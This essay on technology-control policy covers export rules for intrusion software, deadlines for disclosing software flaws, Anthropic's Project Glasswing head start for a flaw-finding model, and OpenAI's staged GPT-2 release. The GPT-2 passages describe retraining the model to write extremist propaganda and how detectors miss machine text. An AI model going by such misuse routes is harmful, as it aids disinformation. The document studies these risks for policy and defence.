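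BIS also interpreted the Wassenaar entries broadly. It applied them to commercial products for *penetration testing*, in which a company hires people to break into its own network, and to "proprietary research" on flaws and how to exploit them.

An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a *zero-day exploit* uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Under the proposal, an exploit itself needed no licence, but unpublished information on how to develop one did. A delivery tool that contained or supported zero-day exploits also needed a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. The same default applied to tools with *rootkits*, programs that hide inside an operating system and alter what it does.

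### Researchers and companies object

Bratus told BIS that the wording covered much of defenders' daily work. His main example was the malware sandbox, a sealed environment in which analysts run captured malware and watch it. Most antivirus engines contain one, and it is designed to communicate with intrusion software. Security courses and hacking contests give students deliberately weak programs to attack, so they generate and deliver intrusion software too. He wrote that a rootkit technique in an antivirus program may be structurally indistinguishable from the same technique in malware, "differing only in the end-case of use".

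He thought the exemption for exploits did little good, because researchers need to exchange explanations as well as samples. A software maker that receives only a *proof of concept*, a small exploit showing that a flaw is real, may block that one exploit without fixing the flaw.

BIS tried to separate research from weapon-making by requiring a licence for information on making an exploit work reliably, but not for information about a flaw and its causes. Bratus replied that software makers give low priority to flaws that attackers can't exploit reliably, so the control would restrict the research those companies value most. EFF (2015) objected that researchers use the same tools to write an academic proof of concept and a zero-day exploit for sale, and that the only difference between the two is "the existence of a price tag". This overstates the similarity, since a buyer may pay for reliability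 and support that an academic demonstration lacks. But a researcher working with a software maker may also need to make an exploit reliable.

Some of the alarm came from the American interpretation of the Wassenaar text rather than the text itself. British officials, who had been applying their version since January, told Privacy International that it required no licence for reporting a flaw, for zero-day exploits or for tools that unlock iPhones. Privacy International therefore thought that many critics had misread the rule, although it agreed that the American text protected research poorly. Just Security, a law and policy site, was less reassured by the drafters' intentions and doubted that the wording could cover products like FinFisher without also covering rootkits, information about flaws and automatic updaters. If officials in two countries can interpret the same words so differently,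 exporters depend more on officials' judgment than on the definition.

Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, expected the company to need thousands of export licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some in-person conversations. A manager at the software company VMware described one bug report that passed from a researcher in Poland to his employer in the Netherlands, then to VMware's staff in the United States, Canada and India. Sharing the report would have required several licences, including some for American employees to talk to foreign colleagues in neighbouring cubicles.

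In *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin* (Goodwin, 2016), Microsoft estimated that it would need hundreds or thousands of licences. Each would take 6 to 10 hours to prepare and about 30 days to approve. The company said it handled more than 1,000 tips a year that might need one. At one licence per tip, the paperwork would occupy three to five full-time employees, which Microsoft could easily afford. The month's delay is the stronger objection, since attackers may already be using the reported flaw.

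These were forecasts by companies that wanted the rule gone, and they assumed its broadest reading. But there was some practical evidence from Japan, where the controls were already in effect. Lemos (2015), in *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, reported that Hewlett-Packard had withdrawn its hacking contest from a Tokyo conference because licences were hard to get in Wassenaar countries.

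The control on network surveillance, which Wassenaar members adopted at the same meeting, caused much less trouble. It also defines products by function, but it covers only those that perform every function on a long list. A product must work on a network that carries the traffic of a whole city or country, search that traffic for personal identifiers and map the relationships between people. BIS thought only five or six systems would qualify. A definition by function can evidently work when hardly any legitimate product performs every listed function.

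### From the withdrawal to the rule of 2021

BIS received more than 260 comments by the deadline, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. The bureau withdrew the proposal in late July 2015. At the hearing the following January, Ganzer said that the industry's reaction had surprised the negotiators and that many of the criticisms were "right on the mark".

The United States then had to persuade the other members, 31 of which had already implemented the controls. On 1 March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that it had asked them to delete the entry on technology for developing intrusion software, as Hall (2016) reports in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. They would not agree to narrower language that December, although the Americans had added security specialists to their team. A year later the members accepted four changes:

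- Controls on platforms now applied to "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of the looser wording about operating it or communicating with it.
- Tools that only deliver updates authorised by a system's owner or operator no longer needed a licence.
- Know-how became exempt when people exchanged it for *vulnerability disclosure* or *cyber incident response*.
- A note preserved governments' right to check that exporters were complying.

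The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records the new notes and defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it, for the purpose of getting it fixed. Whether an explanation of an exploit was controlled could now depend on why someone sent it and to whom. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had helped rewrite the rule, told CyberScoop that people doing such work would no longer have to worry about licences. Hinck was more cautious, because the members had kept the broad definition of intrusion software and some legitimate security tools serve neither exempt purpose.

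BIS issued its new rule in the Federal Register (2021) on 21 October that year. The rule keeps the definition too, but adds an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send controlled items to most of the world without applying. The exception depends on the destination, the customer and the use:

- It does not cover embargoed destinations.
- It generally excludes government customers from countries on a wider American list of security concerns, with some allowances for police and incident-response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
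- It excludes private customers in a smaller set of those countries, except for disclosure and incident response. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies can still receive most of the items related to intrusion software.
- It is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against an information system without its owner's authorisation.

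The last condition restores the owner's consent, which was missing in 2013. Consent isn't a property of software, so BIS could not include it in a description of the software. Instead, BIS made exporters responsible for what they know about the software's use.

BIS expected the rule to produce 170 new applications a year. It estimated that the paperwork would cost $2,520 in total, at half an hour per application. That estimate excludes the time companies spend working out whether they need to apply. BIS also had no export data for the new categories, so it extrapolated from much broader trade statistics. It expected the licence exception ACE to cover about 1,010 shipments in those categories and leave only 50 needing a licence. The law firm DLA Piper took almost the opposite view in its briefing *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), which described the exception as so "highly fact-specific" that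 only a narrow subset of exports could use it. The guidance that accompanied the rule, BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), contains 34 questions.

The rule took effect in March 2022, and BIS made it final that May in *Information Security Controls* (2022). Many penetration-testing products contain encryption, and American law classifies those as encryption items, which have their own exception. Sellers using that exception would have escaped the condition on unauthorised use, so BIS added the same condition to it in the final version, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

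### One exploit, three tests

Suppose an American researcher has an exploit that breaks out of a phone's sandbox and copies the owner's messages. She offers it, with a full explanation, to six recipients abroad. Whether she needs a licence depends on a single test.

Under a *function test*, she needs a license if the software does what the 2013 definition describes. Under a *purpose test*, she needs one if she knows or has reason to know that the recipient will use it on a phone without the owner's permission. Under an *end-user test*, she needs one if the recipient is from a country that a government lists as a concern. The real rules combine these simplified tests and exempt the exploit itself.

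| Recipient | Actual use | Function test | Purpose test | End-user test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone maker in Germany | Fixes the flaw | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Security firm in Germany | Tests a client's phones with permission | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| German police | Read a suspect's messages | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Private company in a listed country | Tests its own phones | Licence | No licence | Licence |
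| Spy agency of a listed country, posing as a tester of its own phones | Reads a journalist's messages | Licence | No licence if the lie is convincing | Licence |
| Front company in Germany | Passes the exploit to that agency | Licence | No licence if the lie is convincing | No licence |

The function test flags every sale in the table, whether harmless or dangerous. Its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is therefore 1, so the result doesn't help the licensing officer tell which sales are dangerous.

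A purpose test separates the phone maker from the police, but it depends on what the seller knows, so an honest seller will misapply it when a customer lies. It also covers sales to the German police, whose hacking may be lawful, because the police don't ask a suspect's permission. That may be acceptable, since a licence application at least gives an official a chance to review the sale.

The end-user test is the easiest to apply because a seller can look up the buyer's country. It stops a spy agency in a restricted country even if the agency lies about how it will use the tool. But it also burdens a private company in that country that wants to defend its own phones, and it lets through every buyer in a friendly country.

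Only the function test stops the front company, and it does so by stopping every buyer. Under a narrower rule, someone would have to investigate the buyer and track the exploit after delivery to catch that sale.

### Whether the controls reached the spyware trade

Wolf named three companies whose products the negotiators had in mind: Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France. No one seriously doubted that Hacking Team's product fell within the definition, so its case is a good test of what happens once a product is covered.

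According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, Italy's economic ministry was already restricting Hacking Team before the EU-wide controls began. Citing human rights, it made the company apply separately for every export. The company complained to its contacts in the government and the security agencies that this could destroy it. In April 2015, three months after the EU controls took effect, the ministry granted it a global licence instead, which left it freer than it had been before the controls. The licence covered 46 countries, and Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked* lists Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among them, alongside Australia, Canada and Japan.

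That summer hackers published Hacking Team's internal files, which exposed its sales to authoritarian governments. Italy revoked the company's global licence in spring 2016. A Privacy International statement republished by IFEX (2016) mentions both the leak and the strain in relations with Egypt, a Hacking Team customer, after the Italian student Giulio Regeni was tortured and killed there. After the revocation, Hacking Team only had to go back to applying for licences country by country. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) reports that the company's spokesman said it expected approvals for sales outside the EU. The licence requirement allowed Italy to restrict the company's exports, but the government did so only after the leak and a diplomatic crisis.

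In May 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling the company's spyware to Turkey without the required export licence. The contract dated from early 2015, weeks after the EU controls began. Journalists and human-rights groups had filed a criminal complaint in 2019, after FinFisher software was found on a website aimed at supporters of the Turkish opposition. The FinFisher companies had filed for insolvency before the managers were charged. Under the export control, prosecutors could charge an offence much simpler to define than complicity in repression, but they brought the case eight years after the sale.

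Governments have since relied more on naming companies. In 2021 the United States put NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, on a list of foreign companies to which Americans may not export without a licence. This approach doesn't require a definition of spyware, but a company can reappear under another name. In April 2025 a group of states led by Britain and France adopted a voluntary code of practice on commercial hacking tools.

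Approving a customer also does not guarantee how the customer will use the tool. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that spyware from Paragon, another Israeli company, had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. Paragon presented itself as a supplier to democracies. An Italian parliamentary committee later confirmed that Italy's intelligence services had used the product on activists who rescue migrants at sea, and found that the services had legal authorisation. An end-user test that approved sales to democracies would have allowed the sale to Italy.

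### What carries over to generative tools

Bratus's objection also applies to defining image editors by function, but it weakens as the function narrows. "Software that alters photographs of people" is broad in the same way as the 2013 definition of intrusion software, and would cover film studios' work and edits to holiday photos. Minnesota's nudification law is closer to the network-surveillance entry, because few legitimate products meet every condition in its definition. Voice cloning has no comparable set of conditions, because a dubbing studio and a fraudster both want a convincing copy of a particular voice.

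An exporter must not sell when it has "reason to know" of unauthorised use, and this duty also transfers fairly well to companies that sell generative tools. A site that advertises undressed pictures of classmates clearly has reason to know how its tool will be used. The maker of a general-purpose image editor may learn of such use from complaints and its own records. EU law applies related tests of purpose and foreseeability to AI systems.

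Licensing the customer, as export controls do for spyware, would work badly for nudifier sites. Spyware companies sell to governments under large contracts and often help to run the product afterwards. There are few such sales, so an official can examine each one. Nudifier sites receive millions of visits a month from people who may give no name, and officials can learn almost nothing from a user's country about whether the person in the photo agreed. Officials could more realistically license or prosecute the sellers, app stores and payment companies, which are far fewer than the users.

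Another gap is that BIS does not apply its export rules to publicly available software. Wassenaar has a similar exemption, which protects open research. An equivalent exemption for generative models would cover every open-weight image model, including those that people have retrained to make nudes. Without the exemption, the law would burden thousands of developers who publish models for ordinary purposes, and it would still not remove the copies already on people's computers.

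The complaint that did most to defeat the 2015 proposal, that waiting for licences would delay security work, is weaker when applied to image tools. A hospital's network could stay open to an attacker who already knows the flaw while researchers wait a month for a licence. Delaying a face-swapping feature by a month would mostly deprive its users of some amusement and its maker of some revenue. A regulator can therefore tolerate a clumsier rule for image tools than security researchers could accept for exploits.

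## Does delay help defenders? Lessons from disclosing software flaws

Anderljung and Hazell advise postponing broad release until safeguards are ready, which assumes that somebody will use the time to prepare. For decades, security researchers have argued about a similar delay. Someone who finds a flaw in a program must decide when to tell the public, because the details that help people defend themselves also help attackers.

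### From full disclosure to deadlines

Under *full disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw publishes its details immediately. Supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw, that users can take precautions once they hear of it, and that software makers fix public flaws faster than secret ones. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the details after a fix is released or a deadline passes. Its supporters reply that most users can do little until a fix exists, while attackers can start working on attacks as soon as the details are public.

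Coordinated disclosure without a deadline leaves the timing to the software's maker. Researchers at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had worked that way for more than a decade. They switched to deadlines because many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to the team's disclosure FAQ (Project Zero, 2019).

The CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of flaws and passes them to software makers, had adopted a deadline much earlier. In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq, a mailing list for discussing flaws, that it would publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. It allowed exceptions, for example when attackers were already using a flaw. Both camps complained about the compromise. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting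 for a fix "plays into the hands of the bad guys", who don't need 45 days. He also thought CERT would be criticised whatever it did. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day limit.

Project Zero set a 90-day deadline. It soon published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time, and after the controversy that followed, it added a 14-day grace period for makers that had already scheduled a patch, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. Some people distrust a deadline that Google imposes on its rivals. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in competitors' products. But Project Zero also lists Google's own failures, and in early November 2026, five of the six overdue reports in its *Reporting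 Transparency* concerned Google's Android software and Pixel phones.

### One flaw under a 90-day policy

On 27 February 2026, Project Zero reported a flaw in Apple's system libraries. The public tracker lists the main dates, and the rest follow from the rules in force at the time.

1. Apple received a private technical description of the flaw, with notice that the details would become public after 90 days, on 28 May.
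2. Within about a week, Project Zero announced that it had reported something. The notice named the maker, the product and the deadline but gave no technical details.
3. Apple released a fix on 11 May, day 73, and the first known user's device was protected the same day.
4. Other users then had 30 days to install the update before the details were due to become public on 10 June, day 103.

The early announcement was new in 2025. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, explained that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chip designer may repair its driver, the software that lets a phone use the chip, months before the phone's manufacturer includes the repair in an update. Willis called this delay the "upstream patch gap" and hoped that manufacturers would ask for fixes sooner if they knew a flaw existed. Little is known about when fixes reach users. Of 57 reports from 2026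 that makers had resolved by early November, the tracker gives a date on which a user's device was first known to be protected for only 11.

Project Zero changed its rules again on 13 November 2026. It now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed, and will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026) gives three reasons in *Policy and Disclosure*. First, language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner. Second, they let attackers work out almost immediately what a patch repairs, so the extra 30 days had begun to give users a false sense of secrecy. Third, Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, which left little time to negotiate over each one.

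The table applies each rule to Apple's flaw, assuming that the fix would always have arrived on day 73.

| Rule | Details become public | Relative to the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Day 0 | 73 days before |
| Project Zero from January 2028 | Day 30 | 43 days before |
| CERT/CC | Day 45 | 28 days before |
| Project Zero from February 2027 | Day 60 | 13 days before |
| Project Zero since November 2026 | Day 90 | 17 days after |
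| Project Zero from 2021 to November 2026 | Day 103 | 30 days after |

The assumption leaves out the purpose of the shorter deadlines, which is to make Apple work faster. But some makers told Project Zero that they might stop trying if they had no hope of meeting a deadline, so Silvanovich is shortening it in stages.

### Do makers and attackers react to publication?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether vendors patch a flaw sooner when its details are published. They combined records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, and compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that hadn't yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects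 patched faster than closed-source vendors. Disclosure wasn't random, so differences between the flaws may explain part of the effect.

Project Zero's record fits this result. Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. The other 60 missed the deadline. One company's response time improved by 40% over seven years. These figures lack a comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers prioritize its reports over those from people who set no deadline, so some of the speed may have come from delaying other fixes.

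Publication also alerts attackers. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched the security company Symantec's records of files downloaded to 11 million computers. They picked out malicious files that exploited known flaws and checked whether those files had appeared before the flaws became public. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before publication, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to early attacks. On average, these attacks had gone on for 312 days before publication. Afterward, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times.

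These numbers support arguments for both early disclosure and delay. Ten months of secret attacks is a long time for users not to know about a danger, while a 100,000-fold increase is a strong reason to have a fix ready before publishing. However, the sample includes only flaws that attackers exploited, so it can't be used to estimate how often attackers exploit a typical flaw.

Project Zero argues that the unfixed flaws it has published have hardly helped attackers. Each report usually covers only one part of a working attack, and people skilled enough to build the rest could generally find another flaw themselves. That argument depends on the rest being hard to build. If language models have made this as easy as Silvanovich believes, publishing an unfixed flaw and leaving it secret and unfixed are both more dangerous than they used to be.

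### Rescorla's doubt

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2004) questioned whether well-meaning researchers should look for flaws at all. If attackers would never have found a flaw, publishing it gives them a new way to attack anyone who is slow to install the fix.

His comparison can take a simple form. Let r be the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, S the harm attackers would then do with it, and D the harm they do after publication to users who haven't installed the fix. Finding and publishing the flaw reduces harm only if

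rS > D

Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 secret exploits for the research organisation RAND in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. If r is 5.7%, S must be more than 17 times D. The estimate may be too low, because Ablon and Bogart could not count outsiders who found a flaw and told nobody.

Finding flaws could still be worthwhile if each repair left noticeably fewer for attackers to discover. Rescorla looked for evidence of this in records of flaws in several operating systems, but he couldn't rule out that people had kept finding flaws at a constant rate for years, as they would if the supply were practically unlimited.

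Ozment and Schechter (2006) replied with *Milk or Wine*, a study of seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. They separated flaws in the original code from flaws that later changes introduced. Reports of flaws in the original code slowly became less frequent, and the median flaw there survived for at least 2.6 years. So repairs can deplete the flaws in stable, carefully maintained code, but Rescorla may still be right about products whose makers keep adding code.

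Project Zero says attackers find the same flaws often enough to influence its policy, and Silvanovich thinks AI has made this more likely. That would mean a higher r, which strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws but weakens the case for giving makers a long time to fix them.

### When the flaw is a face or a voice

People disagree about when to disclose software flaws, but nearly all of them expect someone to fix the flaw. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn AI researchers against borrowing conclusions from a field where problems are so easy to fix. OpenAI, for example, borrowed explicitly from that field when it described the staged release of its text generator GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

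Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use what is published but not to discover it themselves. For a technical paper on face-swapping, that zone might include a competent programmer, while an app with an upload button extends it to a fourteen-year-old.

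Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new, enough people work on a solution, and an effective solution exists and is inexpensive to distribute. Software meets these conditions well because makers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and devices install it over the internet. Locks meet them poorly. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

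People who misuse AI often exploit social habits, which are harder to change than software. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud succeeded because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Automatic detection may help, but it could require monitoring everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine ones.

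Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will help misuse more than it helps prevent it. They consider only security and leave out the ordinary benefits of openness. They were also writing about research papers, so their conclusion needs some adapting for finished tools. Delaying release helps defenders when someone can make a fix, the deadline pushes them to make it, and the fix reaches the people at risk.

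In software, one company usually meets the first condition and much of the second, and it risks its reputation if it misses the deadline. When the "flaw" is that a tool can copy a face or a voice, different people fill that company's role in different cases.

| What someone copies | Who can act | Available fix | Does a release date push them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's voice, to pass a bank's telephone check | The bank | Stop accepting a voice as proof of identity | Yes, because the bank may have to bear the losses |
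| A relative's voice, to ask for money | Each family, and to some extent banks | Agree on a password; hold suspicious payments | Hardly, since most families won't know the date |
| A politician's voice, to mislead voters | Phone companies, platforms and the politician | Block or label the recording; deny it | Somewhat, before an election |
| A classmate's face, to make a nude picture | Platforms, schools and app stores | Remove copies and ban the tools | Little, because the harm falls on the classmate |

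The bank is most like the software maker, because it can change one procedure and protect every customer at once, including those who have never heard of voice cloning. Advance warning of a convincing voice cloner therefore helps a bank in much the same way that a private report of a flaw helps Apple.

Families can also protect themselves, but each has to do it separately, and the people fraudsters target are often the last to hear the advice. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt the value of simply warning society about fakes, because people who learn to distrust everything will also distrust what is true.

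A person shown in a fake nude can't change her face the way a developer can patch software, and platforms usually remove such pictures only after other people have seen them. An undressing tool released after a year's delay would work just as well on her photograph. A delay could give legislators time to ban such tools, but that is a reason to wait for the ban rather than for a fixed number of days.

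A deadline also threatens different people in the two cases. Project Zero can put pressure on Apple by threatening to publish a flaw, because publication embarrasses Apple. A developer who announces that an undressing function will be released in 90 days mainly threatens the people in the photographs, who have no way to fix the problem by then.

### Project Glasswing

Delaying a release should help most when the people at risk are software makers. This was the case in April 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders and attackers need the same function to find flaws, since both can give the model the same code and ask the same question.

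Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model first so that they could secure their software. The partners it named at the launch on 7 April included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*).

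The partners therefore had nine weeks before general release. Under a 90-day policy, even a flaw reported on the first day would still have been almost four weeks from its disclosure deadline when that release came. The safeguards were meant to extend the partners' advantage by keeping some of what they had from the public. On 22 May, less than three weeks before the release, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough for such models.

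How long the head start could have lasted depends on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. The UK's AI Security Institute called it a step up in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit known flaws, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. In early November, almost exactly seven months after the launch, Markovic's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reported that an upcoming OpenAI model could exploit flaws on a large scale and had written a patch for each one.

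The gain in *finding* flaws is harder to judge. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one new flaw, of low severity, in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in this work may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

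Large partners used the time well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October, Anthropic reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, who may not have fixed all the flaws they verified.

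Open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, had much more trouble keeping up. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Most of the 90 days still remained, and Anthropic expected many more patches, but some maintainers had already asked it to slow down. Anthropic said that progress was now limited by checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than by finding them. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

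The gap between findings and fixes had widened by November. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of its open-source work, of which 217 were marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in two months.

The fix rate of about 0.6% (217 of 37,966) is unfair to the maintainers, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Figures from September allow a better estimate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 flaws marked as fixed and 2,096 that maintainers had received but not confirmed as fixed, which gives a fix rate of about 9%. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes at the time, so the true rate may have been about twice as high. Either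 rate is far below Project Zero's, although Project Zero reports fewer flaws and mostly to companies with paid staff.

*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, adds that outsiders can see only this open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly repairs it, the public figures don't include the repair. The figures therefore cover the part of the programme where fixing flaws was hardest. Information about the part where the head start probably helped most comes mainly from Anthropic and its partners.

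Attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that the head start worked and makers repaired the flaws in time. The 1,654 findings marked as duplicates are more informative. If well-meaning researchers keep finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools probably can too. VulnCheck thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first.

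When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the repaired software. AI can write many of the patches, but The Hacker News cites evidence that these patches can introduce new security problems, so someone still has to check them.

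## What staged release of generative models achieved

Project Glasswing gave software makers a head start on repairing flaws. Developers of text, image and voice generators have also held features back, but usually nobody could fix the problem during the delay. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on what people do between stages. OpenAI documented these periods in unusual detail for GPT-2, a text generator it released in four steps in 2019.

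### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. Larger versions tended to write more coherent text, so OpenAI used size as a rough measure of danger.

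| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Credibility out of 10 | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | – | A paper on the model |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 | Samples from all four versions and a simple detector |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 | A report and a model contract for sharing unreleased systems |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 | A better detector |

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI. In their first study, they picked the most readable samples and showed them to readers as news. Readers found samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two larger versions was about 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles. The second study, which produced the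 scores in the table, used an automated process because a spammer would not select every article by hand. Many readers noticed errors in the articles and explained them away.

OpenAI used these results to support both caution and release. In August, it wrote that findings like Cornell's made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November, it wrote that the small gain from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the largest version. The November argument concerns marginal risk, but OpenAI measured the margin from a model it had published three months earlier, and a developer can always find little added risk this way if each step is small enough. Measured from the version released in May, the gain is 0.84, more than four times as large.

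Detectors were less successful than OpenAI had hoped. When GPT-2 picked each word from all possible next words, the simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. When GPT-2 picked from only the 40 most likely words, the figures rose to 97% and 93%. The detector that OpenAI published in November recognised about 95% of the largest version's output.

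In August, however, OpenAI had written that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The reason follows from Bayes' rule. If machines wrote one post in 100 and a detector were equally accurate on human and machine text, 95% accuracy would give a likelihood ratio of 19. The odds that a flagged post was machine-written would then be 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. At 99.9% accuracy, the ratio would be 999 and the probability about 91%. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its detector wasn't accurate enough to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgment and other evidence, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

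Abusers could also retrain the model. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, an early detector's accuracy fell to 76%. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. They tested this propaganda on a detector called GROVER, which caught only a small share of it but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. A platform could therefore suspect an account after a few detections, even if the detector missed most of the account's posts.

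OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns, looking for misuse of GPT-2. It found people discussing misuse, but no working tools and very few explicit plans. These people had little technical skill, and most had lost interest by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concede that this monitoring would probably not reveal the work of governments or skilled criminals.

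By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, published their own replica, partly to show that replication was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had intended to publish one too but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Larger language models were public by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

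### Harm, knowledge and a norm

Supporters of staged release can claim that it prevented harm, produced knowledge, or set a norm for other developers. The evidence from GPT-2's release supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

The claim about harm has the weakest support. OpenAI found little misuse, but that is consistent both with the delay having worked and with GPT-2 never having been much use to abusers. For the delay to have prevented harm, somebody must have wanted the largest version, been unable to manage with a smaller one or a replica, and then met better defences in November. OpenAI found hardly anyone in its monitoring who met even the first condition. Solaiman and colleagues also hoped that the public would use the nine months to learn to mistrust what it reads "a little more", but they did not measure whether it did. Their report came out with the final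 version, so it could not cover what people then did with it.

There is much better evidence that the delay produced knowledge. Before the final release, people outside OpenAI knew how credible the text was, how easily extremists could retrain the model and how far detectors fell short. Some of this work did not require a delay, because OpenAI could have given partners access before announcing anything. The samples OpenAI published in May were particularly useful. Detectors trained on text from larger versions of the model also worked on text from smaller ones, but those trained on smaller versions worked much less well on larger ones. Anyone building a detector therefore needed output from the largest version, which OpenAI published six months before releasing that version itself. GROVER's developers had argued that researchers need large generators to defend against them. Publishing samples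 met part of that need with much less risk than releasing the model.

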